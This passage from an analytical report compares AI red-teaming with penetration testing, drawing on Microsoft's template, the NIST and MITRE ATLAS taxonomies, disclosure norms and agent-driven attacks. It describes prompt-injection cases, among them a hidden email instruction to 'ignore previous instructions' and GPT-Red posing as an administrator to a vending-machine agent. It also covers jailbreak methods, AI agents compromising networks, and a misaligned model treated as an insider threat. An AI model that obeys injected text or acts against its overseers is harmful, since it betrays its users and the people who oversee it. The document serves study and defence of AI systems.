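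A single attack can also combine several of these means and results. In one Microsoft operation, testers discovered the names of functions inside an application by writing prompts in a language that is rare in training data. They then used hidden instructions to make the model write a script that called those functions, ran the script, and copied users' private data.

### Microsoft's template

Microsoft's AI red team describes its findings with the same five entries, whether or not they involve an attack. The *system* is the model or application under test, and the *actor* is the person the testers imitate. The third entry, *tactics, techniques and procedures*, covers what the actor does. A tactic is a broad stage of an attack, such as reconnaissance, a technique is a method, such as scanning a network, and a procedure is the exact steps needed to repeat the attack. The *weakness* is the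 flaw that makes the attack possible, and the *impact* is the resulting damage.

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to begin with the impact and work backward to the ways someone could cause it. This helps testers avoid spending weeks on an attack that would hurt nobody. Testers also need to know what the system can do and where people use it. If a small model can't read base64, a way of encoding text as an unreadable string of characters, testers gain little by disguising harmful requests that way. A model also poses a much greater risk when it summarizes patient records than when it helps with fiction.

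Two of Microsoft's published cases show the range of cases the template can cover. In one, testers examined an AI video-processing application that relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. A specially made video file could make the server request internal resources on the attacker's behalf. This was an ordinary software flaw, and the developers fixed it by updating FFmpeg and isolating it from the network.

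In the other case, testers asked an image generator for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without mentioning gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labeled the genders in the pictures by hand. The listed impact is content that may reinforce stereotypes, and the listed actor is an "average user."

The red team imitates ordinary users because a system can fail someone who isn't attacking it. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user gets it by accident than when a user works to obtain it. This is plausible for content that hurts its reader, such as encouragement to self-harm. It seems wrong for a nerve agent recipe, since someone who receives it by accident will most likely do nothing with it, while someone who spent a week getting it may well use it. So testers can't rank ordinary users and attackers until they know what the harm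 is.

The template suits ordinary users less well than attackers. In another case, testers posed as people in distress, including some who spoke of harming themselves, to see how a chatbot responded. The list of tactics for this case includes "defense evasion," although a person in distress isn't trying to evade anything. Microsoft takes its tactics and techniques from catalogs of attacks wherever it can, and those catalogs contain few terms that describe someone asking for help.

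### An email with a hidden instruction

Bullwinkel and colleagues also give an example that could fall under either kind of testing. In it, an assistant summarizes a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message containing hidden text that tells the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and show a malicious link. When the user asks for a summary, the assistant includes the link, which then appears to come from a trusted source.

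In Microsoft's template, the system is the email assistant, the actor is the scammer, and the technique is prompt injection. The weakness is that language models have trouble distinguishing the developer's instructions from the material they process. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware if the user clicks it.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, compares this weakness to SQL injection, an attack on databases that security specialists have dealt with for decades. An attacker types a database command into a box meant for, say, a name, and a carelessly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model receives both as one stream of text, so developers have no equally reliable way to keep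 them apart.

A penetration tester might report that an outsider with no account can control what the assistant shows a user by sending an email. The report would also cover what the attacker could reach on the user's computer after the user clicks a link. It might recommend removing links that come from incoming messages and denying the summarizer access to other private data.

A behavioral tester might report that, in 12 of 200 attempts, the model obeyed an instruction in a text it was only supposed to summarize. The tester would compare results across wordings and languages, and might recommend training the model to give less weight to instructions in documents. The tester would then try again with new wordings.

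Both reports would be accurate, and the developer could use both repairs. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect better defenses to combine changes to the model with changes to the software around it, but they also warn that developers must assume a model given untrusted input can produce any output. If so, the penetration tester's repairs are more dependable, because removing the link protects the user even when the model obeys the scammer.

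The attacker is also different in the email example. In what Vassilev and colleagues call a direct prompting attack, such as a jailbreak, the attacker is the system's main user. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who can alter something the model will read, and the main user is often the victim. Behavioral testers who only imitate hostile users would therefore miss the scammer's attack. A defense designed for jailbreakers, such as closing the account where the malicious link appeared, could even punish the victim.

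Vassilev and colleagues describe a hidden instruction that makes an email assistant send the same malicious email to everyone in the user's contacts, so that the attack spreads by itself. An attacker could also tell the assistant not to use its search tool, or give it a slow task to finish before it answers. The assistant would then be less useful, and the user might never learn why.

### How NIST and MITRE classify attacks

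NIST's taxonomy separates means from results more finely than the four-part table above. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal and by the capabilities the attacker needs. An attacker with *query access* can send the model prompts. One with *training data control* can poison the model's training data, and one with *model control* can change its parameters. The scammer with the email has *resource control*, the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read.

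Three of the goals (disrupting availability, violating integrity and compromising privacy) correspond closely to the traditional concerns of information security. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add *misuse enablement*, or getting around the owner's restrictions on how the system is used. The nerve-agent recipe belongs in this category, since it fits the other three poorly. The taxonomy doesn't divide misuse by subject, because attackers often use similar techniques whether the forbidden subject is weapons or fraud. This makes sense for studying how safeguards break, but it doesn't help testers judge how dangerous an answer is.

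An earlier edition treated jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. Willison (2024), a software developer, called this a misclassification in a blog post. In a prompt injection, untrusted text overrides instructions from someone the system should trust more. A jailbreak doesn't need trusted instructions to override, because it can work on a model whose only restrictions come from its training. The current edition uses "direct prompting attack" as the general term and defines a jailbreak as one aimed at restrictions on output, but its index still lists misuse under "prompt injection."

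The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalog of attacks on AI systems, groups attackers' techniques under 16 tactics, which correspond to stages of an attack. MITRE links 14 of them to tactics in ATT&CK, its older catalog of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The other two, gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on one, are specific to AI. Some of the overlap was a design choice, since MITRE modeled ATLAS on ATT&CK, but it still shows that the same stages can describe much of both kinds of attack.

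The two classifications place the attacks discussed so far as follows.

| Attack | Goal in Vassilev and colleagues | Technique in MITRE's ATLAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extracting training data with prompts | Privacy compromise | LLM Data Leakage |
| Stealing weights by intrusion | Privacy compromise, though ordinary intrusion is out of scope | Exfiltration via Cyber Means |
| Getting weapons advice with a jailbreak | Misuse enablement | LLM Jailbreak |
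| Planting a backdoor through training data | Integrity violation, or misuse if the trigger works as a jailbreak | Training Data Poisoning |
| Hiding an instruction in an email | Integrity violation, or privacy compromise if data leak | LLM Prompt Injection |

The catalogs differ most in how they treat jailbreaks. Vassilev and colleagues treat getting around the restrictions as a goal in itself, while ATLAS treats it as a step toward something else, such as making the model leak data, write a fraudulent email, or use a tool that the attacker has no permission to use. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* similarly describes an injection as a possible foothold for the rest of an operation. A penetration tester would think about the email this way, because reaching the assistant is only the beginning of the attack. This approach suits the nerve agent case less well, since the jailbreaker may need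 nothing more from the model once it answers, and the remaining steps happen in a laboratory.

Neither catalog helps much with weight theft. NIST's taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, which using a stolen password does not do. ATLAS lists theft by "cyber means" but describes it in one sentence and refers readers to ATT&CK for the rest. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK's section on business systems had 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in October 2026. A team testing both the security of the weights and the model's outputs therefore needs ATT&CK as well as an AI catalog. Microsoft's red team uses ATT&CK together with ATLAS.

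ATLAS also rates how mature each technique is. Jailbreaks, poisoning and theft by cyber means have the highest rating, "realized," while leaking data through prompts is rated one level lower, "demonstrated." These ratings apply to AI systems in general, so they don't show that anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights or poisoned its training data.

MITRE's ATLAS covers harm to victims outside the developer. Its *External Harms* category covers damage to an organization, its users or the general public. One subdivision is *Societal Harm*, which includes exposing children to vulgar content, and another is the theft of an AI company's intellectual property. A copied model and a corrupted chatbot can therefore fall under the same heading, even though their victims have little in common.

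Both catalogs assume an adversary. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude flaws such as inaccuracy that cause harm without an attack, so their taxonomy would not cover Microsoft's image generator. Khlaaf's list suits such cases better because, besides a system's uses, users, assets and points of attack, it includes characteristics such as age, disability and race. Someone using it would think to look for the stereotyped secretary even though nobody had attacked the image generator.

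Any shared threat model will need regular revision. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases. A project with banks, security companies and others contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, and much of the recent work concerns agents. If a developer copied a list of attacks into its test plan a year ago, the plan may lack several that now matter.

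### When the model is the adversary

The attacker in a threat model can also be the AI system itself, a case that Google DeepMind calls misalignment and Sinha and colleagues compare to an insider threat. An agent working inside a company resembles a disloyal employee in that it already has credentials and a legitimate reason to open files. Testers therefore assume it is past the outer defenses and examine what it could reach, whether anyone would notice, and which actions should need a second person's approval. The comparison is imperfect because a company can test the same model thousands of times but can't check its past employment. Microsoft's template defines the actor as a person, so it would need a wider definition to cover this case.

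### Different answers to the same questions

In a threat model for weight theft, the attacker may be anyone from an amateur to a state agency with an enormous budget. They want the model's weights and need a way into the systems that hold them, and the developer is the first to be harmed. In a threat model for the nerve agent, the attacker may be anyone with an account and a little money who wants working instructions, and the victims are third parties.

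The two jobs need different threat models in the sense that every answer is different, so a developer who has planned carefully for the spy may still be unprepared for the customer. But the questions are the same, and Microsoft's experience suggests that one team can record the answers in one format. A single format also makes room for data extraction, backdoors and prompt injection, which would have no obvious place in separate formats for intruders and jailbreakers.

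Weight theft can also harm the same third parties that an ordinary jailbreak puts at risk. A thief can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, which MITRE counts as a form of jailbreak. A developer who counts only its own losses from theft will therefore underestimate how much protection the weights need.

A shared template would need more detail about harm than Microsoft's gives. In one published case, testers found that a model that usually refused illegal requests in text often complied when the same kind of request was in an image. The impact entry, "Generation of illegal content," describes the output but not who could be hurt or whether the answer would help anyone commit a crime. The equivalent entry for a stolen file can be short, because losing the file is already a harm.

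Adding a success rate and the rule that the output broke would also help. A success rate matters less for ordinary security flaws because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues note, testers can usually reproduce such flaws. Microsoft's red team defines its categories of harmful content with the company's Office of Responsible AI, so readers of its findings would need those definitions too. A penetration tester who has copied a file can usually fill in both entries in a few words.

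## Whether the two need different skills

Penetration testing and behavioral elicitation both take skill in getting a result and skill in judging it, and they differ mostly in the skill needed to judge it. A penetration tester who reaches a model's weights usually knows it, while someone who persuades a model to describe how to make a nerve agent may not know whether the description is right.

| Task | Skills for carrying it out | Skills for judging the result |
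| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying weights out of a network | Network and software exploitation | The same |
| Extracting training data | Machine-learning engineering, prompting | Text matching, some privacy and copyright law |
| Getting poisoned data into a training set | Machine-learning engineering, knowledge of data suppliers | The same |
| Getting weapons instructions from a model | Prompting | Chemistry or biology |
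| Seeing how a chatbot treats a suicidal user | Sustained, believable conversation | Psychology |
| Getting hate speech in another language | Prompting in that language | Local knowledge, the developer's policy |

Security-style testing already draws on several professions. The researchers who recovered a model's final layer through OpenAI's API needed linear algebra, which doesn't help with tricking employees into revealing passwords. Supply-chain testing requires different knowledge from either. Majumdar and colleagues point out that an attacker can get into a developer's pipeline by compromising an outside code library or a development tool. A security firm could be well qualified to attack a developer's network but have nobody who can test how the developer trains its models.

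Behavioral elicitation required little technical skill when most targets were chatbots. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the best performer on Gray Swan's original contest platform was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking models. Contestants now attack agents, for instance by planting hidden text on a website, and Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are both able and willing to do this. He still thinks an undergraduate from a nontechnical field could become fairly competent without years of experience, though he has a reason to sound encouraging because his company needs recruits.

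### Simple attacks and expert judges

Attackers can often succeed without using gradients, as Microsoft's image jailbreak shows. Testers often got the model to help with illegal activities just by overlaying their instructions on a picture. A gradient-based attack would have needed a lot of computation and full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a study of 100 web pages that may have fooled a phishing detector. The pages' creators had used tricks such as cropping, masking and stretching logos.

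Simple techniques can still be hard to use well, however. In FAR.AI's test of Grok, an experienced red-teamer's combinations of known techniques worked far more often than random combinations of the same techniques. Red-teamers can also still use gradient-based attacks against open-weight models.

Microsoft's other lesson is that people have to stay involved, and the case in which testers posed as people in distress shows why. The chatbot's replies could do damage without being illegal or even rude, so the red team began writing guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines describe each scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and sort the possible harms by severity.

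Bullwinkel and colleagues report that a model judges simple matters well, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but is less reliable in medicine, weapons and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity case makes it harder to treat penetration testing and behavioral elicitation as separate professions, because when a jailbroken model writes malware, a security specialist has to judge whether the malware would work.

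Some tests need both kinds of skill. In another Microsoft case, testers jailbroke a model into playing a scammer and supplied it with persuasion techniques. They then connected it to software that turned its text into natural speech and the victim's speech into text. Building this automated phone scammer took some programming as well as an understanding of how people get fooled.

Languages are harder to plan for. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Although it had done the later stages of training only in English, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. It is an open question whether this holds for languages with much less text online. A translated test can also miss threats or insults that only people in a particular country would recognize.

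### The tools

Penetration testers have had standard tools for years. Kali Linux is a version of the Linux operating system that comes with many security programs. Metasploit is a library of ready-made attacks on known software flaws. To use it, the tester picks a flaw, names the target machine, and chooses what the attack should do once it gets in.

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave ten professionals machines running Kali Linux and recorded how they attacked a university's network. All ten began by scanning for active machines and services. They then used programs that check for known vulnerabilities, guess the names of hidden web directories, or attack databases through web forms.

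The best-known tools for testing models are newer. Microsoft's PyRIT supplies sets of prompts, converters that disguise them (by encoding them, for example), automated attack strategies, and scorers that rate the answers. Nvidia's garak has a similar design, with *probes* that carry out attacks, *generators* that are the systems under attack, and *detectors* that check whether an output shows that the attack worked.

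A Metasploit attack usually exploits one flaw in particular versions of a program and stops working once the owner installs the patch. A garak probe can be sent to almost any system that takes in and returns text, but it may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Success is also harder to confirm with garak. After a successful Metasploit attack, the tester can run commands on the target machine, whereas garak relies on a detector to classify the output, and the detector may miss a successful attack or count a failed one as successful.

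In both jobs, a good tester checks their tools' output. At the university, the strongest professionals combined automated scans with careful manual analysis, while the weaker ones trusted their tools too much and missed opportunities. A tester who knows one set of tools can probably learn the other far faster than a penetration tester can gain a chemist's expertise.

### Seventeen interviews in China

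Testers also have to get colleagues to act on what they find. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming of generative AI or worked closely with it. The participants included company employees, outside contractors, engineers who tested on the side, university researchers and an expert on crisis management. The researchers recruited them online and then through referrals, and used the first two interviews to refine their questions. The other 15 interviews averaged 46 minutes. Two coders sorted the transcripts into 266 codes, which the team grouped into 31 categories and then into broader themes.

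Testing came late in most of these organizations. Eleven interviewees said red-teaming began after the software was finished, and four said it began just before release. A serious finding at that stage threatens the schedule. One contractor said his boss hinted on the fifth day of a test that the red team should let the defenders, or *blue team*, win. Another contractor's team got into a weather-prediction system through a backdoor and paused its sensors. Managers ordered the team to stop, and the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

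Ren and colleagues call this organizational resistance. They also found inertia. For example, testers who work closely with the developers look for flaws where the developers have already thought to look. Their third theme is mediocrity, or doing just enough to satisfy a regulator. One outside expert tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords. An engineer at an online retailer said of compliance with safety rules that "we'll aim to be the second least."

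Attacking and defending often overlapped. Some interviewees simulated attacks and also recommended repairs, sometimes on the same day. Working with outside experts was difficult. Psychologists helped one company build a therapy chatbot, but they didn't know how such models work. Their standard questionnaires were sound, but users often felt confused or dissatisfied when a chatbot administered them, so the company shortened the questionnaires. A chemist who joins a red team might likewise need time to learn how people use the model.

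Seventeen interviews can't show how common any of this is, especially outside China. More than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience. Ren and colleagues also excluded testers whose work had nothing to do with harm to users, so the study offers little evidence about testers who try to steal model weights. But the weather-prediction case was an ordinary break-in, and it met the same resistance as tests of a model's outputs. Penetration testers, too, need enough standing to deliver bad news. That is hard to get on a project like the government one where six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers.

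### What testers have to look at

Penetration testers spend much of the day reading configuration files and scan results. Behavioral testers may spend it asking models for descriptions of violence or child abuse, and they have to read the answers closely enough to grade them. Several people told Ren and colleagues that this work had harmed them or their coworkers, especially when it involved images and video. Most of their employers offered no formal psychological support. One tester said the company gave some guidance in meetings but left employees responsible for their own mental health.

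The burden also fell unevenly. One woman said her company gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, because men who complained changed jobs or left, and managers thought women were less likely to quit. The study included only two women, so this is close to a single person's account, but the researchers note similar patterns in earlier work on content moderation.

Microsoft says that testers need ways to disengage when necessary and mental health resources. A security firm that takes on behavioral work would have to add these to its usual contracts, and should probably ask staff which subjects they are willing to test. Automation could reduce testers' exposure to disturbing material, but someone must first label examples of it to train a classifier. One interviewee who had done such labeling compared it to a chicken-and-egg problem.

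### How much of the work AI agents can do

The ten professionals at the university competed against AI agents on a network of about 8,000 machines. Each finding earned points for its technical difficulty and severity. Lin and colleagues built a system called ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises others that investigate several targets at once. One version placed second out of 15 entrants, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and nine of its eleven reports were valid.

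That version cost $59 an hour to run, about the same as a professional's average pay. The cheaper version, at $18 an hour, came seventh and beat half of the professionals, but only 55 percent of its reports were valid. In one false alarm, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had sent it back to the login page. It also struggled with graphical interfaces and missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found. Both versions did get into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers could not load its page.

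The IT department knew about the test and let through some actions that it would normally have blocked, so the contest shows how well agents find flaws but provides little evidence of whether they can avoid detection. It also used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports on later tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking challenges and completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have about a 97 percent chance of at least one success. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and in a real company the failed attempts might well have raised an alarm.

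A newer version of Mythos then cleared all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. In November 2025, the institute estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. It shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that pace.

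Agents have made similar progress at attacking models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an OpenAI model that learned prompt injection by playing against other models. The attacker earned a reward when its injection worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their original task. The attacker could usually change only one thing the defender would read, such as a search result. OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a 2025 public contest. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of them, compared with 13 percent for human red-teamers.

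GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing in a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

Part of GPT-Red's advantage over people comes from practice against the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human red-teamers when it wrote one attack per scenario, and did much better when it could test its attacks first. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses. In these tests, people chose the goals and the places where GPT-Red could hide its instructions.

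Other agents are taking over some of the planning. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite the program that generates jailbreaks, using each round's results to guide the next. On models not used in those rounds, its average success rate was 17 percentage points higher than the best existing method's. Dheekonda and colleagues instead leave strategy to a human operator and let an agent run the attacks. They cite a 2025 benchmark on which the best models solved 61 percent of 70 challenges in attacking AI systems.

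Agents are easiest to trust when a program can check the result, such as whether a server ran the attacker's command or the vending machine's price changed. For jailbreaks, GPT-Red's training used written rules to score how close an answer came to the most harmful one possible. Applying such rules to a nerve-agent recipe requires knowledge of chemistry. Microsoft's warning about AI judges dates from early 2025, and newer models may apply such rules better, but a developer would need chemists to find out.

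Agents therefore weaken one of the main reasons for keeping separate teams of attackers. The same person could plausibly supervise agents attacking both the network and the model, and call in specialists when the results need judging.

### The complaint that both jobs are too narrow

A team that did both jobs would still be testing something a company had already decided to build. Majumdar and colleagues think this misses the original purpose of red-teaming, which was to challenge plans and assumptions before anyone acted on them. They want red-teaming to cover seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. They call this macro-level red-teaming and treat tests of the model itself as a micro-level part of the work. They add a meta level for risks that arise when models, people and organizations interact.

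At inception, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and who might misuse the solution. At retirement, it would ask what happens to stored personal data and to people who still depend on the system. Engineers would look for flaws in the model, policy experts for conflicts with regulation, ethicists for problems with values, and specialists in the field for real-world effects.

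In the nerve-agent case, starting earlier could lead someone to ask whether the training data needed to include detailed material on chemical weapons, which neither a jailbreaker nor a penetration tester would normally ask. If the developer removed that material early, both the jailbreaker and the thief might get less out of the model. The interviews in China also support starting earlier, since managers resisted findings partly because the software was already finished. Ren and colleagues recommend the same.

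Feffer and colleagues have a different worry, that red-teaming can become *security theater*, which reassures people without protecting them much. All six of the exercises they examined found risky behavior, and none led the developer to withhold the model. The exercises may still have been useful, because a developer can fix a problem and then release the model safely, but the public reports were often too vague for outsiders to tell. Feffer and colleagues add that conflicts of interest may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an external team that would recommend it often has no power to enforce it.

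They also surveyed 104 research papers. Sixty-nine dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that nearly everyone rejects, such as leaking private information. They argue that attention to the first kind of harm comes at the expense of the second.

The proposed remedy is a list of questions for the testing team to answer. Before the test, the team should state which version of the model it will test, what threat it is testing for and what would count as success. During the test, it should record who takes part and what time, computing power and access they have. Afterward, it should say who will see the report, who is responsible for repairs and how anyone will check that they worked.

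These questions are hard to answer for the seven-stage proposal. A team given three weeks to reach the weights knows when it has finished and whether it succeeded, but a team that has to challenge a product's assumptions from first idea to retirement may never finish and has no obvious equivalent of an attack success rate. A company could hold a workshop on the social effects of its chatbot, change nothing, and say that it had red-teamed the inception stage. Much of the work also already has other names, such as impact assessment and auditing, and Feffer and colleagues say developers should do both in addition to red-teaming.

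Majumdar and colleagues concede some of this. They expect serious coordination problems, say that the tools still have to be developed, and acknowledge that cybersecurity practices may not transfer to systems that behave unpredictably. They do ask organizations to record each finding, rank it by risk and verify the fix, which would give outsiders something to check.

The wide remit works better as a way of choosing tests than as a test. A mixed group could go through the seven stages and turn each worry into a question that somebody can answer by a set date. For example, an engineer and a chemist could together settle whether a tester can still find chemical weapons instructions in a sample of the filtered training data, whereas "Have we thought about misuse?" is too vague to score.

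## Whether the two need different disclosure norms

A hired red team reports to its client, and their contract determines who else may see the findings. People working independently also find flaws, and they have to decide whom to tell, how much to reveal and when to publish. People in software security have had about 30 years to work out answers to these questions, and people who test AI models could in principle adopt those answers.

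### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose a researcher discovers that a certain request makes a popular web server program return private files. The researcher sends the maintainers a private report with enough detail to reproduce the problem. The maintainers reproduce it, judge how serious it is and write a fix. They also obtain an identifier for the flaw in the public CVE catalog. Some organizations can assign these identifiers for their own products. Cattell and colleagues give the example of the Apache Software Foundation, with MITRE handling appeals.

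Once the fix is ready, the maintainers publish a notice with the CVE number so that users know to update and scanning programs can look for the old version. The researcher usually waits a little longer before publishing the full technical details. If the maintainers never answer, the researcher can turn to an outside coordinator, such as Carnegie Mellon's CERT Coordination Center, and publish once the deadline passes.

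The customary disclosure deadline has been 90 days, but AI is making that look too long. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) covers flaws the company finds in other people's software. From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days to deal with serious flaws and 45 days for the rest. It will aim to contact a coordinator after 15 days of silence instead of 30, and will publish full details 30 days after a patch instead of 45. If attackers are already using a flaw, the deadline remains seven days.

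Anthropic's reason is that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each month that somebody else discovers a given flaw. The chance of that happening within 90 days is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. If better models raise the monthly chance to 40 percent, the 90-day chance becomes 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent, and keeping the flaw secret offers much less protection. But with a short deadline, details may be published before the maintainers have fixed the flaw, which reveals it to attackers. Anthropic says it will include a patch or workaround with its reports where possible, and will negotiate a longer schedule for flaws that nobody can fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure or in a technical standard.

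AI companies don't always complete these steps even for security flaws. A company that fixes a flaw in its own servers protects all its customers at once, so CVE numbers for hosted services are rare. The omission matters more when customers choose which version to run. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the three companies paid bounties for flaws found in their AI agents but assigned no CVE numbers and published no advisories. Someone still running an old version might never learn that it is vulnerable, and a vulnerability scanner wouldn't flag it.

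Developers can also be slow to fix reported flaws. The security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting AI assistants to other computer systems. According to *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026), developers had released fixes for the five flaws the firm had made public, but many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed.

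### Where jailbreaks strain the process

An outsider who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent can also begin with a private report, if there is somewhere to send it, but the later steps of disclosure are harder.

To confirm the report, the developer has to reproduce a result that may occur only some of the time. If a jailbreak works on 5 percent of attempts, an employee who tries it 20 times has a 36 percent chance of seeing only refusals and may dismiss the report. It takes 59 independent attempts to have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. If the developer's fix then cuts the success rate to 1 percent, 59 new attempts will all fail more than half the time, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the jailbreak no longer works. A useful report therefore has to state the exact prompt, how many attempts the tester made, and how many worked. It should also give the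 date, because developers often change hosted models without telling users, and Cattell and colleagues note that outsiders can no longer reproduce a problem after the change.

The repair may be incomplete. A model's behavior comes from its training data, and CSET observes that this makes machine-learning vulnerabilities harder to identify precisely, though they can be easy to exploit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) are more optimistic, writing in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak. Both views can be right, because a developer can train a model to refuse requests that use one disguise, or add a classifier that catches them, and still leave the model open to a different disguise.

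A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io, describes universal jailbreaks as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs." The finder has to work out which companies to warn, and the first company to publish a fix may alert attackers to the same weakness in the others' models. With open-weight models, even a perfect fix reaches only people who download the new version, and an attacker can keep the old one indefinitely.

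After most users of a web server have updated it, an attacker gains little from reading how the old version failed, but a published jailbreak may still work with a few changes, or on a model whose developer ignored the warning. The evidence can also be dangerous, since the most convincing proof that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent is the explanation. A tester could send the developer the prompt and a description of the answer, and let the developer reproduce the answer. Sending sexual images of children as evidence may be a crime, because even possessing them is illegal in many places.

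Security agencies have still tried to adapt their methods. UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint project with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, examines how far vulnerability disclosure can help with AI safeguards. According to Professional Security, the two bodies suggested principles for programs that receive reports of bypasses, both those that pay for reports and those that don't. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that they also thought bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic could help in the same way that disclosure helps with ordinary software.

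### Flaws that nobody can fully fix

Security specialists can reply that they already live with flaws like these. The best-known is Spectre, which researchers published in January 2018. To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory, and an attacker's program can use them to work out another program's passwords or other secrets.

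Spectre affected chips from Intel, AMD and Arm, so no single company could have fixed it. The flaw came from the processors' basic design, and companies could only reduce the risk with software and firmware changes, some of which slowed computers down. Attackers had to repeat their measurements because the results were noisy, and researchers kept finding new variants for years. Coordinated disclosure was still useful. The finders warned the chip makers about seven months before publication, far longer than the usual 90 days, and much of the software industry had at least partial defenses ready or nearly ready when the news came out.

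The comparison with Spectre is evidence against the claim that disclosure makes sense only when there is a patch, but it is a weaker guide to publishing jailbreaks. An attacker generally had to run a carefully written program on the victim's machine to exploit Spectre, whereas someone who finds a jailbreak on a forum may only need to paste it into a chat window. The chip makers were also few enough to agree on a publication date, which would be much harder for everyone who runs an open-weight model.

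Security specialists handle recurring weaknesses by cataloging kinds of weakness separately from individual cases. CVE lists cases in particular products, while its companion, CWE, lists kinds of weakness, such as failing to separate database commands from data. When a company fixes its product, it resolves the case, but no one assumes that the kind of weakness has disappeared.

AI testers could do the same. The class might be "the model complies with harmful requests when they are encoded," and an instance might be that one encoding worked on a named version of a model in 40 of 100 attempts on a given date. The developer could then truthfully call the instance fixed while the class stayed open. Cattell and colleagues propose a counterpart to CVE called Common Flaws and Exposures. Attackers can combine techniques in too many ways for such a catalog to list each one, so it would make sense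 to include only instances that are easy to repeat and work on many requests.

Existing vulnerability catalogs have treated AI flaws inconsistently. In 2020, CVE accepted a flaw in an email filter from the security company Proofpoint. The filter revealed enough about its scores for an attacker to copy the underlying model. Another team found a way past Cylance's malware detector, and the CERT Coordination Center published a note about it, but the flaw never received a CVE number. Both findings helped attackers get past a defense. Cattell and colleagues conclude that the disclosure system lacks precedents for such cases.

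### The repeated word, from OpenAI to Google

ChatGPT revealed training data when asked to repeat a word forever. This flaw went through the usual disclosure process. Nasr and colleagues discovered it in July 2023, told OpenAI on August 30, and published on November 28, 90 days later. OpenAI patched it, but researchers found the same flaw in models that Google released afterward.

OpenAI had patched only the exploit, so the first half of this history is less of a success for ordinary disclosure than it looks. Nasr and colleagues distinguished between the exploit, asking for endless repetition, and the underlying vulnerability, the model's memorization of its training data. A developer can block the exploit by filtering out requests to repeat a word many times. Removing the memorized text is much harder, and the later experiments with whole books show that other prompts can still extract such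 text.

A private report to Google in 2023 would have added little, so the lack of one does little to explain the second half. In the original tests, the trick had worked only on ChatGPT, so there was no other affected company to warn. The paper was already public when Google released the later models, and several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind.

A shared list of known flaws, with every developer testing each new model against it, would probably have helped more. Programmers do something similar within a company when they keep an automatic test for every bug they fix, so that the bug can't return unnoticed. Ordinary disclosure norms don't require this across companies, because a firm can usually learn little about its own code from a flaw in another firm's. Language models are much more alike, since developers train them in similar ways on much of the same text.

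### Reporting flaws as well as vulnerabilities

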